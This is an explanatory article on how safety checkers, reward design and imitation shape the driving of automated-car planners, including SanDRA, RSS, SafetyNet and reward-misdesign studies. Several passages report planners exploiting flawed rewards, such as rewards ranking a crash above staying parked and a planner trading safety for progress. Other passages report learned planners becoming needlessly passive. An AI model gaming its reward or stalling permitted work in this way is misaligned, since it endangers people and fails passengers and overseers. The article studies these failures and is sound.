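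Suppose an oncoming car is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s². After one second it has travelled between 6 and 14 metres. After three seconds it has travelled between 6 and 66 metres, so the checker must treat a 60-metre stretch of road, plus the length of the car, as possibly occupied. Assuming that the driver obeys a 50 km/h speed limit (about 14 m/s) lowers the upper figure to 41 metres and shortens the stretch to 35 metres. Much of the test's usability depends on assuming that drivers follow traffic rules like this one.

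*Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses a road with a no-passing sign to show how a checker can remove illegal movements. If the checker deletes only the forbidden area, the automated car must still avoid places that the other car could reach only by driving through that area. A more exact calculation removes those places too. The region to avoid is then smaller but still contains every legal movement of the other car, so the automated car is more likely to find a safe trajectory.

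A checker also has to establish that the car can physically follow the trajectory. Spieker and colleagues use a separate test that covers both the car's physical limits and its own compliance with traffic rules.

Whether a proposal passes depends on how gently the fail-safe trajectory brakes. A car travelling at 20 m/s takes 2.5 seconds to stop when braking at 8 m/s² and 5 seconds at 4 m/s². The checker has to predict other road users' movements for that whole time, so more proposals fail if the fail-safe trajectory brakes gently. Orzechowski and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between comfort during a fail-safe manoeuvre and the probability of needing one.

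### SanDRA: checking a language model's decisions

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies set-based verification to a large language model that chooses driving manoeuvres. The system, SanDRA, gives the model a written description of the road, the car and the nearby vehicles. The model returns a ranked list of actions, usually three. Each combines a speed choice (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane choice.

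The checker tests the listed actions in order. For each one, it calculates the positions and speeds that the car could reach while carrying out the action and staying clear of other road users. If there are none at some point within the next few seconds, the action fails and the checker tries the next one. SanDRA executes the first action that passes, or has a trajectory planner compute a detailed trajectory for it. If no action passes, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

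This test is more conclusive when it rejects an action than when it accepts one. Calculating the exact set is generally infeasible, so SanDRA calculates one that is slightly too large. If even that set is empty, the car has no safe way to carry out the action. Otherwise, a safe trajectory probably exists, but a planner still has to find it.

In one example, the car was approaching traffic lights in a German town at 7.7 m/s, and the user's instruction was "drive faster". The language model, GPT-4o, ranked accelerating into the right-hand lane first and moving into that lane at the same speed second. Both failed the test because of vehicles ahead. The third choice, slowing down in the current lane, passed. When Lin and colleagues added three German traffic rules to the test, the third choice failed too, because the car could not keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead without braking abruptly,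 which one of the other rules forbids without good reason. The fail-safe trajectory then brought the car to a standstill, despite the user's instruction to drive faster.

Lin and colleagues also tested SanDRA in closed-loop motorway simulations, using both the simple test and the strict one. In the simple test, the checker assumed that every other vehicle would hold its speed. In the strict test, it allowed for the whole set of possible movements. They ran both tests with and without the traffic rules, in three settings that differed in traffic density and number of lanes. Each cell of the table lists the results for the three settings in order, and the distances are averages over the runs that the car completed without a collision.

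| Assumed movement of others | Traffic rules in the test | Runs without a collision | Distance travelled (m) | Time steps spent in fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | No | 83.3%, 73.3%, 83.3% | 114.4, 93.7, 98.7 | 6.5%, 6.8%, 7.3% |
| Most likely | Yes | 100%, 96.7%, 100% | 84.4, 68.4, 72.5 | 25.2%, 25.0%, 26.1% |
| Every possible one | No | 100%, 100%, 100% | 113.6, 88.6, 86.4 | 3.8%, 7.4%, 7.9% |
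| Every possible one | Yes | 100%, 100%, 100% | 85.6, 70.1, 72.2 | 25.9%, 26.9%, 25.8% |

Without the traffic rules, the car crashed in a sixth to a quarter of the runs under the simple test. The fallback did not always help, because the car sometimes had no safe action left by the time the prediction proved wrong. The set-based test prevented every collision. It hardly reduced the distance travelled in the first setting, but reduced it by about 12 per cent in the third.

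The traffic rules reduced the distance much more. Lin and colleagues explain that most simulations began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead, so it had to brake hard in the first few steps to restore the gap. The set-based test also reduced comfort. Without the traffic rules, the car complied with the ban on unnecessary hard braking for about 14 to 16 of the 30 time steps with the set-based test, compared with 20 to 22 with the simple test.

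Each setting had only 30 runs of about six seconds, and the other vehicles followed a standard driver model. The simple test also covered the next 3 seconds and the set-based test only the next 1.6, so the two tests differed in more than the assumed movements. The results are still good evidence that the choice of test matters, since the same language model ranked the actions in all four versions.

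Checking was also far quicker than deciding, taking 0.033 seconds on average. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to produce its list, which is far too slow for a moving car, and a much smaller model that ran locally took 0.67 seconds.

### Who decides how cautious the checker is

At 20 m/s, a gap of 40 metres is unsafe by the first row of the RSS table and safe by the second. The rows differ only in b, the braking that the rear car must apply in an emergency. A higher b lets the car follow more closely, but its passengers must put up with harsher braking on rare occasions, and the car has less spare braking capacity on a wet road. Mathematics can't determine whether the shorter gap is worth this, because the answer depends on how much risk and discomfort people will accept. A nervous passenger and the driver behind may disagree about that.

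A checker therefore has preferences built into it that the planner cannot override. They are cruder than a planner's objective, because the checker only sorts trajectories into acceptable and unacceptable ones. But if the people affected would classify some trajectories differently, the checker is misaligned with them too. Set-based verification has the same problem, because someone must choose the limits assumed for other road users' speed and acceleration, as well as the braking in the fail-safe trajectory.

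Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who developed RSS at Mobileye, acknowledge that a very high B covers almost everything the front car might do but makes the automated car extremely defensive. With no limit on B, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic cannot flow normally. They argue that regulators should set reasonable values, which could differ between automated and human-driven cars and between dry, wet and icy roads.

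The engineering association IEEE has standardised part of the choice. Its standard IEEE 2846, outlined in a presentation (IEEE, 2022), lists common traffic situations and the aspects of other people's behaviour that a safety model must make assumptions about. When one vehicle follows another, for example, the model must assume a limit on how hard the vehicle in front brakes. The standard covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and occurs at a credible or measurable rate. This includes some illegal behaviour, such as a pedestrian crossing against the signal. A set-based checker that allows only for legal movements is more lenient than the standard in this respect, at least until somebody visibly breaks a rule.

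The standard expresses the limits as symbols and does not assign them values. A literature review by the same group found maximum pedestrian speeds of 1.8 m/s for walking, 4.0 m/s for jogging and 12.4 m/s for running, which is about as fast as the world's best sprinters. A checker that allowed for 12.4 m/s would have to slow the car down for almost anyone on the pavement.

IEEE has since published a guide to finding suitable values and approved an amendment that adds lane changes and more types of road user. The IEEE working group states that the standard does not deal with errors in perception or prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

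In January 2022, IEEE could find only two numerical assumptions of this kind in regulations. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping classed any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and a German text allowed a car to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using the German figure for B in the RSS example, instead of 8 m/s², adds 5 metres to the gap.

The German regulation that Verkehrslexikon reproduces refers to general traffic law for the distance to the car ahead. When giving way, the car must stay more than three seconds from a calculated collision with anyone who has right of way. Any departure from that number needs a documented justification based on a systematic safety assessment.

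The United Nations rules on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, require the car to drive at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). Minutes of a March 2026 meeting, posted on GlobalAutoRegs, describe the draft as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and on-road monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. So manufacturers will probably still choose most of the values themselves, and will have to defend their choices to the authorities.

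## How planners' objectives depart from what people want

No matter how cautious the checker is, the planner's objective determines which acceptable trajectory the car drives. That objective can differ from what people want because of the reward developers write or what the network learns from recorded driving.

### Mistakes in a written reward

According to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), a driving reward would have to reflect progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience, and the effects on everyone outside the car. Outcomes that the developers leave out don't affect the reward, so a planner whose reward covers progress but not the passengers' experience may learn to accelerate and brake harshly. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement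 Learning*, found nine published rewards with no term for comfort.

Most of the value of a drive comes at the end, when the passengers arrive, so the planner gets little feedback along the way. Developers therefore often reward behaviour that usually goes with good driving. Of the 19 papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 did this. Some penalised the car for leaving the centre of its lane, changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead or having its turn signal on. Another rewarded overtaking.

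Every rule that rewards or penalizes a particular driving behavior is wrong in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. One group trained a car for a racing game and reported that it missed the best racing line, partly because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

Even progress is hard to define. If a reward gives points for the proportion of the route completed, a ride service that always drops passengers off halfway earns the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather commute with the second. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that if a reward measures progress by speed or distance travelled, a car can earn points by driving away from its destination.

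Developers also have to decide how much each term counts. The eight research groups that told Knox and colleagues how they had done this all used trial and error. They trained a planner, watched it drive, adjusted the reward and trained again. This can remove the faults that developers notice, but the adjusted reward may still fail on roads where nobody has tried it. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) still lists it as a problem that developers compress safety, comfort, efficiency and obedience to the law into a single number.

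### Two tests of a reward function

Developers can find some faults in a reward formula before training. In the preference-ordering test, a developer picks two drives that nearly everyone would rank the same way and calculates whether the reward gives the same ranking. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination.

One of the rewards they tested came with CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts 2 points if the car moves entirely into the other lane, and 0.00002 points if the car is a total wreck. Suppose the route is 1 kilometre long, and the car reaches 60 km/h, swerves into the other lane halfway and crashes. Its total is

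500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501 points.

The parked car gets 0, so the reward ranks the crash far above staying parked. The penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for rolling forward 0.02 millimetres.

Of the nine rewards that contained enough information for this test, seven gave the crash a higher score than staying parked. One of the seven was for the racing game, where a crash hurts nobody, but the other six were for road driving.

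The indifference-point test asks how reliable the driving must be before the reward ranks it above staying parked. Let p be the probability that a drive succeeds rather than ending in a crash. At the indifference point, the average reward for driving equals the reward for staying put:

p × (reward for success) + (1 − p) × (reward for a crash) = reward for staying put.

One of the two rewards that passed the first test was for turning at a junction. It gives 1 point for completing the turn, and deducts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second that passes. Knox and colleagues estimated a total of 0.8 for a successful turn, −10.1 for a crash halfway through, and −1 for waiting until the time limit of 20 seconds. The indifference point is therefore

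p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.83.

This reward ranks turning above waiting once the car completes slightly more than five turns per crash. Each turn is about 20 metres long, so that is one crash every 110 metres.

The strictest of the nine rewards allowed about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues found that this was about 2,000 times a rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The estimate counts only crashes reported to the police, but the gap is far too large for unreported crashes to explain.

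One reason for developers to keep collision penalties low is that a planner crashes often early in training, and under a heavy penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the planner improves.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, turn the preference-ordering test into a score by applying it to many pairs of trajectories. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs that the reward and a human expert rank the same way minus the number they rank differently, all divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

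Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander, so that the reward matched an expert's choices between pairs of video clips. Five participants could see only the total reward that their weights gave each clip. Landers trained with their rewards reached the landing pad in 20 per cent of attempts on average. The other six also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with the expert's choices, and their landers succeeded in 63 per cent of attempts. Both groups changed their weights more than 40 times on average. The groups were tiny, but the study suggests that even specialists who can see what an expert wants may struggle to express it as weights, and a car's reward has to cover much more than a lander's.

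### Copying drivers without their reasons

Imitation avoids having to write a reward, but a recording shows what a driver did but not why. A driver who slows down before a junction may intend to turn or just be cautious. *CausalDrive* (2026) points out that different combinations of intention and style can produce similar trajectories, so the trajectory alone does not show which combination produced it.

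A planner can therefore learn a pattern that fits the recordings but has little to do with why the drivers acted as they did. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes two well-known cases. In the inertia problem, a planner that receives the car's speed as an input learns that a stopped car stays stopped. This is usually right, because a car waiting at a red light is normally still there a moment later. But behind a double-parked van, such a planner may propose to keep waiting long after the road has cleared. In the copycat problem, a planner that receives a history of recent driving learns to repeat its previous action.

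Developers have found fixes for particular cases, but according to the same paper, nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. The general remedy, repeatedly asking an expert what to do in the situations the planner gets into, is expensive. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) also treats the problem as unsolved. It cites a benchmark in which driving models' accuracy on questions about causes did not correlate with the accuracy of their trajectories. A planner that correctly explains why it should brake may therefore be braking for some other reason.

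The standard formula for training a planner to stay close to the human trajectory can also penalise dangerous and harmless errors equally. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of emergency braking. A planned trajectory that ends a few metres beyond the human driver's may hit the car in front, while one that ends a few metres short is usually harmless.

Recordings also contain drivers with different habits. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) explain in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that simple imitation learns average behaviour. Models that generate several trajectories capture more of the variety, but still favour whatever is most common in the data. If most recorded drivers stayed behind cyclists, the planner will probably do the same, even where overtaking would be easy and safe.

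### Training on scores and preferences

A common score for training planners after the imitation stage is the PDM Score (PDMS), which comes from a benchmark called NAVSIM. The benchmark takes recorded traffic scenes and simulates a four-second trajectory in each:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1:

- NC is for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault.
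- DAC is for staying on the drivable area.
- EP is for progress along the route.
- TTC is for keeping enough time before a possible collision.
- C is for comfort.

NC multiplies everything else, so a serious collision reduces the whole score to zero. A car that stands still safely and comfortably, with no credit for progress, scores 7/12. PDMS therefore passes the preference-ordering test, since it ranks standing still above crashing. But it does badly on the indifference-point test. If a perfect drive scores 1 and a crash scores 0, the indifference point is a 7/12 chance of a perfect drive, so a planner trained to maximise the average score would do better by driving than by standing still even if almost five attempts in twelve ended in a crash. This hardly matters when researchers use PDMS to compare good planners, but it matters more when they use it as a reward.

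*DriveDPO* combines PDMS with imitation. Its planner chooses from a fixed list of 8,192 trajectories, which Shang and colleagues derived from human driving. The planner first learns to give a high probability to trajectories that have a high PDMS and are close to what the human driver did. It then learns from pairs of trajectories. The preferred one scores best on PDMS and closeness to the human driver's trajectory combined. The other is the closest to the human driver's trajectory among those with a PDMS below 0.3. Training raises the probability of the preferred trajectory relative to the other, so the planner learns to tell safe human-like trajectories from dangerous ones.

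Shang and colleagues also trained versions with only part of this method. Imitation alone gave a PDMS of 82.5 out of 100. Training on PDMS alone gave 87.2, with more progress but more collisions. Combining the two gave 88.8, and adding the pairs raised this to 90.0. No person compared any trajectories, so the "preferences" came from the formula and the recorded driver. In a closed-loop test on another benchmark, the planner completed about twice as many routes as VAD, an older planner, but scored 26.8 for comfort against VAD's 46.0.

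People played a larger part in TrajHF, a system that Li and colleagues developed with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. To help find situations in which driving style matters, they looked for occasions when a human driver had taken over from the automated system, for example because it was too aggressive or too conservative. They collected 4,489 short recordings of "aggressive" human driving, then rewarded the planner for staying close to those trajectories.

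Five professional annotators compared the planner before and after this training in 199 scenes, without knowing which version produced which trajectory. They judged the new version at least as good in 75 per cent of comparisons. However, that figure includes ties, and Li and colleagues had chosen scenes in which the old version clearly departed from the desired style. The annotators were also judging which trajectory was more suitably aggressive, not which they would rather ride in. In one scene, the old planner stayed behind vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, while the new one overtook them in the oncoming lane. A passenger in a hurry and the people being overtaken might disagree about which behaviour is better.

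Scores based on human judgement have loopholes too. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a benchmark that compares a planner's trajectory with up to three that human raters have graded. The standard score checks the car's position only after three and five seconds, so a planner can earn full marks while moving implausibly in between. It also counts only the best match, so the planner can specialise in whichever highly rated trajectory is easiest to copy. The paper's training score instead checks the position every second and combines the graded trajectories with fixed weights.

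Developers can also train a model to do the scoring. In *DriveReward* (2026), adding such a model's scores to PDMS made several planners safer but slightly less efficient.

### Aggression and timidity from the same starting point

*Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much the reward can change a planner's driving. The researchers started with a planner that had learned by imitation. It was safe but timid, and in the paper's examples it braked early and stopped short of where a human driver would have been. They trained copies of it with two different rewards.

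The first reward, "Run", was PDMS. The second, "Walk", gave no points to a trajectory that left the road or caused a serious collision. It gave other trajectories points for safety and for ending near where the human driver had ended. Ye and colleagues also trained a planner with Run first and then Walk. The table shows the scores out of 100.

| Training after imitation | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
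|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run only | 94.8 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 85.7 |
| Walk only | 99.1 | 97.3 | 81.5 | 89.7 |
| Run, then Walk | 98.6 | 95.5 | 88.9 | 91.8 |
| Human driver | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

Before this training, the planner scored 81.7 for progress and 87.8 overall. Run made it aggressive. The planner made more progress than the human drivers but collided more often. Walk made it the safest of the three but left it as timid as before.

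A planner can raise its PDMS by accepting some danger. If a trajectory is otherwise perfect, raising its progress from 0.8 to 0.9 raises its score from about 0.92 to 0.96, so a planner could crash in about 4 per cent of scenes without lowering its average score. But the Run planner accepted more danger than the formula can justify, since its PDMS fell by about two points even though PDMS was its reward. Ye and colleagues explain that progress makes up nearly half of the weighted part of the score and is easier to improve than the rest, so the planner learned to drive further before it learned to do so safely. A developer therefore can't predict a planner's objective from the reward formula alone.

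Training with Run and then Walk gave the best overall score but produced slightly more collisions than Walk alone. Whether that is a good trade depends on the weights in PDMS, which were not derived from what passengers want. The test scenes were also short, and the other road users did not react to the car.

All three trained planners scored 100 for comfort, so we can't learn anything about jerky driving from this experiment. A newer version of the benchmark has two stricter measures of comfort, which *HAD* (2026) used to compare rewards for the same planner. The planner scored 41.3 and 3.9 out of 100 with a reward based on distance, and 98.2 and 84.5 with PDMS as the reward. Progress was almost the same with both.

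### Errors that a checker blocks or passes

A checker corrects some of these errors but has no effect on others, as the table shows.

| Error in the objective | Possible cause | What a safety checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks a crash above staying parked | Collision penalty too low | Rejects the dangerous trajectory if its assumptions hold |
| Ranks a very short following distance above a longer one | Too much weight on progress | Rejects gaps below the safe distance and accepts the rest |
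| Ranks waiting above a safe pass | Inertia learned from recordings, or too little weight on progress | Accepts the wait |
| Ranks jerky driving above smooth driving | No term for comfort | Accepts it, unless the checker also limits braking and acceleration |
| Ranks pushing in above letting someone go | No term for people outside the car | Accepts it if the gaps are large enough |

The worst fault Knox and colleagues found is the one a checker handles best. A good checker would prevent the seven rewards that ranked a crash above staying parked from making the car crash, although the car might often have to use its fallback. A checker would also stop many of the Run planner's collisions, but it would accept the Walk planner's overly cautious trajectories unchanged.

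The errors in the last three rows also do not appear in the intervention log. Developers can find them only by measuring progress and comfort directly or by asking people.

### Disagreement about good driving

People often disagree about which of two trajectories is better. *DriveJudge* (2026) examined a collection of human preferences between pairs of trajectories and found many pairs with no clear winner. Typically both trajectories were safe, and the car crept forward in one and stood still in the other. *DriveJudge* removes such pairs because forcing people to choose only adds noise.

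This is reasonable for clips of a few seconds, but it could hide excessive caution. Nobody minds much whether a car behind a double-parked van creeps forward or waits for the next four seconds, but if the planner waits every time, the passengers will mind a great deal after ten minutes. Comparisons of short clips can miss this for the same reason a checker does.

Passengers also differ in what they want from a whole drive. *PersonaDrive* (Lee et al., 2026) combines three levels of urgency with three levels of comfort to describe nine kinds of passenger, from those in a hurry who tolerate rough driving to those who want a slow, smooth ride, and generates a different trajectory for each. The recorded human driving fell between the low and middle levels of urgency and between the middle and high levels of comfort. A planner that copied it perfectly would suit a fairly relaxed passenger but frustrate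 one in a hurry.

Several research groups therefore let the user choose the driving style. *STAGE* (2026) provides a slider for aggressiveness. *Drive My Way* (2026) adapts the planner to a user's long-term preferences and accepts style instructions for the current trip. To train and test such systems, *StyleDrive* (2025) labelled nearly 30,000 driving scenes by style, using both fixed rules and a vision-language model. The two methods sometimes disagreed, and each often identified something the other missed.

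A slider lets passengers who travel separately each choose their own setting, but it gives no say to the cyclist in front or the driver behind. Knox and colleagues include pedestrians, cyclists, local residents and regulators among the people whose interests the reward should reflect, and they expect the right balance to vary by region. They found no established method for measuring how well a reward serves all of these people. Their tests avoid this problem by using comparisons on which almost everyone agrees, such as that staying parked is better than crashing. These tests can show that an objective is unacceptable, but not how long a car should wait before overtaking a cyclist.

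## Progress and comfort under a checker

Passengers' progress and comfort depend on the fallback as well as the planner, because the fallback drives whenever the checker rejects the planner's proposal. The fallback is often slower than the planner, and its driving may be smoother or rougher.

### SafetyNet in simulation

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), from a self-driving team at Toyota, was one of the first systems to combine a learned planner with a checker in real city traffic. The team trained the planner to imitate 300 hours of expert driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. Planners have improved a great deal since, so the results are now more useful for seeing what the checker changed than for judging how well the planner drove.

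The checker tests each trajectory in three ways:

- The car must be physically able to follow it. The checker limits acceleration, steering and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes and which passengers feel as a jolt. Vitelli and colleagues usually set some of these limits tighter than the car itself required, to keep the ride comfortable.
- The trajectory must be legal. It may not run a red light or a stop sign, violate someone's right of way, or leave the drivable surface.
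- It must not overlap the predicted path of any other road user or come too close to one.

If a trajectory fails, the fallback generates several alternatives along the lane. Some keep the car's speed, some keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, and some make an emergency stop. The checker tests these too, and the car drives the one closest to the planner's rejected proposal. The planner's objective therefore still influences what the car does during an intervention.

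Vitelli and colleagues tested the system in closed-loop simulations of recorded 25-second scenes. The other road users kept to their recorded paths but could slow down to avoid a collision. The table shows the number of events per 1,000 simulated miles.

| Event | Planner alone | Planner with checker | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
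| Discomfort braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

A collision here means coming within 5 centimetres of an obstacle, another road user or the edge of the road. Discomfort braking means a jerk below −5 m/s³. The car counts as passive if it has fallen behind the human driver in the recording and is driving more than 5 m/s (18 km/h) slower.

The checker prevented most collisions, but about one still occurred every 220 miles. It relied on a single predicted path for each road user, so it could not offer the kind of guarantee a set-based test does. It also had no rule about how close the car could drive to the line between lanes. In one simulated failure, the planner had brought the car close to that line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could not keep a comfortable distance from the vehicle.

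Vitelli and colleagues call the extra passiveness a "necessary trade-off" for fewer collisions and close calls. But they hope to refine the fallback so that it no longer makes the car more passive, so they may not consider the trade-off strictly necessary.

More than three-quarters of the passiveness was there before Vitelli and colleagues added the checker. More training data improved the planner's other scores, but its passiveness levelled off. They attribute this to the planner learning the wrong causes from its recordings, as in the inertia problem. The checker could not correct that error because it did not reject trajectories for being slow.

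The count probably also understates the problem, because each scene adds at most one passive event, whether the car hesitates for two seconds or stands still for twenty. A ten-minute wait behind a double-parked van would not fit in a 25-second scene.

### Deploying an immature planner

With the checker in place, collisions stayed close to zero no matter how little data the planner was trained on. Vitelli and colleagues conclude that developers can safely deploy immature planners, trained on less than 50 hours of driving, and so develop new planners faster.

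The conclusion is reasonable for test drives, where a safety driver can take over when the car gets stuck and the developers want to find the planner's faults. It is much less convincing for a taxi service, because a checker can make a bad planner safer without making anyone want to ride with it. Without the checker, the immature planners sometimes kept the car still, and a checker accepts that. Even the planner with 300 hours of training had a passive episode about every 3.6 miles once the checker was added.

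The team then tested the planner trained on 300 hours by driving more than 150 miles on public roads in downtown San Francisco, with safety drivers on board. The planner merged, gave way to pedestrians and steered round parked cars without help. The fallback was in control for about 7.9 per cent of the driving time.

At the simulated rate, the car would have had fewer than one collision in 150 miles, so the road test could hardly confirm or refute the simulated figure. The test also produced no figures for passiveness or comfort. The share of time the fallback drove is a poor substitute, because the fallback may have spent those five minutes following the lane smoothly or stopped.

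### Smoother or rougher rides

*SafetyNet*'s checker made the ride much smoother for two reasons. On its own, the planner braked uncomfortably about every three miles. The checker enforced comfort limits as well as safety limits, so it rejected many jolting trajectories that would not have caused a collision.

A checker can add hard braking when the planner is already smooth. In *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020) simulated two hand-written planners on a three-lane motorway. One planner stayed in its lane and never braked harder than 1.5 m/s². The researchers counted braking of 2.3 m/s² or more as hard, so every hard brake with this planner came from the safeguard, their name for the checker and fallback together.

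Cao and colleagues compared their own safeguard, which adapts to the planner, with two conventional ones. The first braked at 4 m/s² whenever the gap ahead fell below the RSS safe distance. The second was based on the worst that nearby vehicles might do, and it could change lanes as well as brake.

At each step, the adaptive safeguard simulates about nine seconds of traffic many times. It estimates how safe the car will be if the planner stays in control, then tries other actions. It intervenes only if one of those actions is safer by a set margin and the gap is already shorter than the RSS distance. A conventional safeguard brakes because the gap is short, even if the planner was about to widen it gently.

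| Planner | Safeguard | Hard brakes per 1,000 km | Interventions per 1,000 km | Collisions in 15,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane | RSS, braking only | 92.6 | 92.6 | 61 |
| Stays in lane | Adaptive, braking only | 58.3 | 58.3 | 54 |
| Stays in lane | Worst case, braking and steering | 95.5 | 96.3 | 66 |
| Stays in lane | Adaptive, braking and steering | 3.9 | 51.0 | 43 |
| Changes lanes | Worst case, braking and steering | 167.1 | 167.7 | 106 |
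| Changes lanes | Adaptive, braking and steering | 56.5 | 80.5 | 78 |

The adaptive safeguard did better than the worst-case safeguard in every comparison, and the car's average speed was about 5 per cent higher with it. With the planner that stays in its lane, the adaptive safeguard almost stopped braking hard once it could steer, because it made about 340 lane changes, compared with about 6 for the worst-case safeguard. The worst-case safeguard passed up helpful lane changes because it could not rule out that someone would make them dangerous.

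The traffic was deliberately aggressive, with other drivers aiming to follow only 0.3 to 0.5 seconds behind the vehicle in front, so these rates would not apply on a real motorway. The adaptive safeguard had an advantage because it predicted the other vehicles' behaviour with the same kind of driver model that controlled them.

The main drawback of Cao and colleagues' checker is that it doesn't work equally well with every planner. It has to predict what the planner will do, and if the prediction is wrong, it may intervene too late. Cao and colleagues support it with collision rates from simulation rather than a proof like Pek and Althoff's.

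Hard braking is a safety problem as well as an uncomfortable one, because the driver behind may not react in time. According to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the federal road safety agency opened an investigation into the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023 after complaints that inappropriate hard braking had led to rear-end collisions. The agency closed the investigation the following year, after Cruise issued a software recall. Under RSS, the driver behind is normally to blame for such a crash, but the passengers can still be hurt.

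### The cost of a gentle fallback

Gentler fallback braking is more comfortable, but the checker then has to predict further ahead and rejects more proposals. Orzechowski and colleagues chose a fail-safe deceleration of 4 m/s² as a compromise.

The table shows the effect for a car travelling at 9 m/s, the speed in their simulations, while another vehicle approaches at 10 m/s. As in one of their scenarios, the other vehicle can brake or accelerate at up to 10 m/s² and may exceed a speed limit of 14 m/s by 10 per cent. The last column gives the length of road on which the other vehicle might be when the car has stopped.

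| Braking of the fallback | Time to stop | Distance to stop | Road the other vehicle might occupy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 1.1 s | 5 m | 11 m |
| 4 m/s² | 2.3 s | 10 m | 28 m |
| 2 m/s² | 4.5 s | 20 m | 63 m |

Braking a quarter as hard makes the uncertain stretch of road nearly six times longer, so passengers get more interventions, though milder ones.

Comfort under a checker depends partly on whether the planner's objective accounts for what the checker will reject. Orzechowski and colleagues simulated a car approaching a T-junction where a container hid one arm of the main road. The car had to slow to about 2.4 m/s before it could see far enough to merge. Its simple planner kept heading for the junction at full speed, so the fail-safe trajectory took over even when no other vehicle was there. A planner that slowed down in time, like a careful driver, would seldom need the fail-safe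 trajectory.

Mobileye has proposed a different way to soften the braking. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) extend RSS to cover any braking pattern, including one that starts gently and builds up at a limited jerk. They designed it for human-driven cars, whose emergency braking systems usually act less than two seconds before a crash and then brake very hard. Their system would start earlier and brake mildly, which would also give the driver behind more time to react.

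Braking gradually at first also requires a larger gap. By their formula, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s² immediately, and about 60 metres if it takes a second to build up to that rate.

### Following distance and traffic flow

Larger gaps mean fewer cars fit on the road, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue in *Vision Zero* that RSS can prevent almost all accidents without reducing traffic throughput, the number of vehicles a road carries in a given time. They contrast it with lowering a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h, which lengthens everyone's journey by about two-thirds, whereas RSS would intervene only when a driver was not being careful. They did not measure throughput to test this claim.

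A rough calculation shows how much lane capacity depends on the parameters. If every car in a lane is 5 metres long, travels at 20 m/s and keeps a gap of d metres, the lane carries 72,000 / (d + 5) vehicles an hour. The human-like driver model that Cao and colleagues used has a target gap of 1.5 seconds plus 2 metres, or about 32 metres at this speed. The other gaps below are RSS distances. They assume a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s² during that time, and a car ahead that brakes at up to 8 m/s².

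| How the car keeps its gap | Gap | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like driver model | 32 m | 1,950 |
| RSS, own braking of at least 6 m/s² | 36.3 m | 1,740 |
| RSS, own braking of at least 4 m/s² | 56.5 m | 1,170 |

RSS reduces throughput by about a tenth compared with the human-like model with the stronger braking, and by 40 per cent with the gentler braking. A faster response would recover much of the loss, and computers can respond faster than people. Mobileye's claim is therefore plausible for some parameter values but false for others. People in the queue behind the car may want a harsher fallback than its passengers do.

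### The San Francisco power cut

Delays can also spread beyond the car that causes them. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the dark junctions with their hazard lights blinking. Some stopped in the middle of a junction, and other drivers had to swerve round them.

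Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. In one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed the cars to pull over and park.

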